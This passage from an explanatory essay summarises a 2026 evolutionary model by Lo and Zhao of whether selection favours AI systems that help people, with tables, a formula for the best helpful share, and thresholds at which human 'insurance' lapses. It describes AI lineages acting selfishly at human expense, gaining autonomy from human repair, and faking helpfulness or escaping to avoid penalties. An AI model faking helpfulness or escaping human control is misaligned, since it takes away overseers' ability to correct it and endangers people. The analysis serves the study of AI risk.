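He is right that the size of the solar system doesn't protect anyone by itself, but it does affect how much an AI would have to care about people to spare them. If its desire for more energy tapers off as it gets richer, even slight concern for people might be enough for it to give up the $77. Mohseni finds that if an AI instead gets more use from each extra unit of resources as its ability grows, it has to be almost perfectly aligned with people to leave them as well off as before. Expansion into space would also start from Earth, so machines might want its land and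 energy long before they could build anything around the sun.

### Helping people as insurance

Butler expected machines to treat people well because they would need them. Lo and Zhao test this idea with a model of natural selection in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a draft from November 2026. They find that selection favours helping people only if people treat helpful systems better than selfish ones. Dependence alone isn't enough, because if one AI lineage makes people richer and people then run more AI of every kind, selfish lineages benefit just as much without giving anything up.

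When a single cause disables a whole lineage of AI systems, people have to choose which systems to restore. If they choose the helpful ones, a system that helps people gives up a little in normal times but is more likely to be restored after a disaster.

A simple case shows why the benefits of this can outweigh the drawbacks. Each generation of AI has a 10 per cent chance of a shock. The table gives the average number of successors per system in normal generations and after shocks. A lineage's long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of these numbers, because its size is multiplied by one of them in each generation. For the selfish lineage, this average is 0.9 ln 2 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.39.

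| Lineage | Successors in a normal generation | Successors after a shock | Average log growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All selfish | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| Half selfish, half helpful | 1.75 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| All helpful | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.36 |

The even mix grows fastest. The selfish lineage does better in nine generations out of ten, but each shock destroys 90 per cent of it. If both lineages started at the same size, the mixed one would be about 150 times as large as the selfish one after 100 generations with ten shocks. Mixed lineages become more common even if none of the systems cares about people or plans for disasters.

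Lo and Zhao derive the share of helpful behaviour that grows fastest. If people help only by restoring systems after shocks, it is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h/k)/(2s − 1)

where a result below 0 counts as 0 and a result above 1 counts as 1. Here p is the chance of a shock and c is the share of normal growth that helping costs. People restore a helpful system with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s, where s is more than a half. After a shock, each system has h successors through its own efforts and another k if people restore it.

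The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts the protection that selfish systems get when people restore them by mistake, and the third subtracts the protection that AI can provide for itself. In the simple case, p is 0.1, c is 0.25, h is 0.1 and k is 0.9, and people never make mistakes, so s is 1. The best share is then 0.4 − 0 − 0.1, or 30 per cent. Its average log growth is 0.45, slightly better than that of the even mix.

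The formula implies two thresholds. The first is for how well people target their help. If they target it too poorly, selection favours no helpful behaviour at all. To pass this threshold in the simple case, people have to restore more than 82 per cent of helpful systems and fewer than 18 per cent of selfish ones. The second threshold is for autonomy, and AI crosses it when it can recover too well on its own compared with the help people provide.

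| Successors after a shock without human help | Helpful share that grows fastest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 per cent |
| 0.1 | 30 per cent |
| 0.2 | 20 per cent |
| 0.3 | 10 per cent |
| 0.4 or more | None |

In this example, the insurance therefore becomes worthless while people can still restore more than twice as much as the AI can alone.

### How the insurance lapses

An AI lineage could cross the autonomy threshold by investing in its own spare parts and repair robots. Lo and Zhao find that when this investment yields more recovery per unit of resources than helping people does, selection favors it exclusively. The lineage still invests in its ability to recover, but it relies on its own machines instead of people.

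AI could also cross the threshold without any new technology. If people can repair only a fixed number of systems, each system's share of their help shrinks as the AI population grows. In the simple case, a fourfold increase would be enough to end all helpful behaviour.

People might also stop checking which systems are helpful, because checking takes effort and everyone benefits from the result, including those who didn't check. In the model, people who check can die out for this reason. They persist only if they get enough extra benefit themselves and enough others are already checking.

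Some helpful behaviour may also not be enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity increases human population growth, selfish activity reduces it, and both effects become stronger as AI becomes more common. If a helpful system does twice as much good as a selfish one does harm, at least a third of AI activity has to be helpful for people to survive as the number of machines keeps growing. In the simple case, only 30 per cent is helpful and the AI can grow without human help, so the human population would eventually decline to zero.

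In the model, an AI that can't recover from shocks by itself is much less dangerous. As the human population falls, there are fewer people to restore the AI, so shocks shrink the AI population and the human population recovers. Heninger similarly argues that an AI that killed everyone would be killing itself, but the process in the model doesn't require the AI to understand this.

Between these cases, chance can decide the outcome. A larger human population can provide more help, so AI gains more from being helpful, which lets the human population grow. The same process can run in reverse. In 52 per cent of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions, helpful behaviour reached the level people needed within ten human generations. Early shocks helped people by holding back the AI population while the human one grew.

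People can also punish selfish systems by refusing to run them. But their tests make mistakes, and if penalties are very severe, a system can do better by faking helpfulness or escaping than by being helpful and risking a wrongful penalty. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, genuine helpfulness does best only when the penalty removes between 12 and 56 per cent of a system's successors. The effect of penalties fades once people lose control over which systems run. If helping reduces growth by 5 per cent, brings no offsetting benefit and there are 50 AI generations to a human one, the number of fully helpful systems relative to selfish ones would fall by about 92 per cent within a single human generation.

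### How much weight the model can bear

Nobody knows how often a failure disables a whole lineage, or how well people would target their help. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of plausible values for an AI that couldn't restore itself. Selection favoured enough helpful behaviour for human survival in only 2.4 per cent of them. The share rose to 99.7 per cent with more favourable ranges for the frequency of shocks, the accuracy of targeting, the burden of helping and the amount of help people need. They warn against treating either figure as a probability. The exercise is more useful for showing that several conditions have to be favourable at once.

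The model also assumes that AI behaviour adjusts at once to whatever grows fastest, although this could take many human generations. It represents human society very simply, with no companies or governments deciding which AI to build. It classes systems as helpful by what they do, so it can't represent a system that understands the selection process and plans around it.

Its most doubtful assumption is that systems in the same lineage choose independently whether to help. Insurance works only if some are helpful while others are selfish. Copies with the same weights tend to behave alike, and if they all do the same thing in each generation, the lineage can't spread its risk. In the simple case, the only options would then be selfishness, at 0.39, and helpfulness, at 0.36, so selection would favour selfishness.

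Rewarding helpful systems in normal times would avoid this problem. Lo and Zhao find that if the reward makes up for what a system loses by helping, selection favours fully helpful behaviour even when shocks are rare and AI can make its own repairs. In the simple case, people would have to add 25 per cent to the normal growth of every helpful system and nothing to that of selfish ones. People could do this only while they still controlled enough of the chips, energy or money that AI needs to grow. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which more reciprocal support makes coexistence possible under a wider range of conditions.
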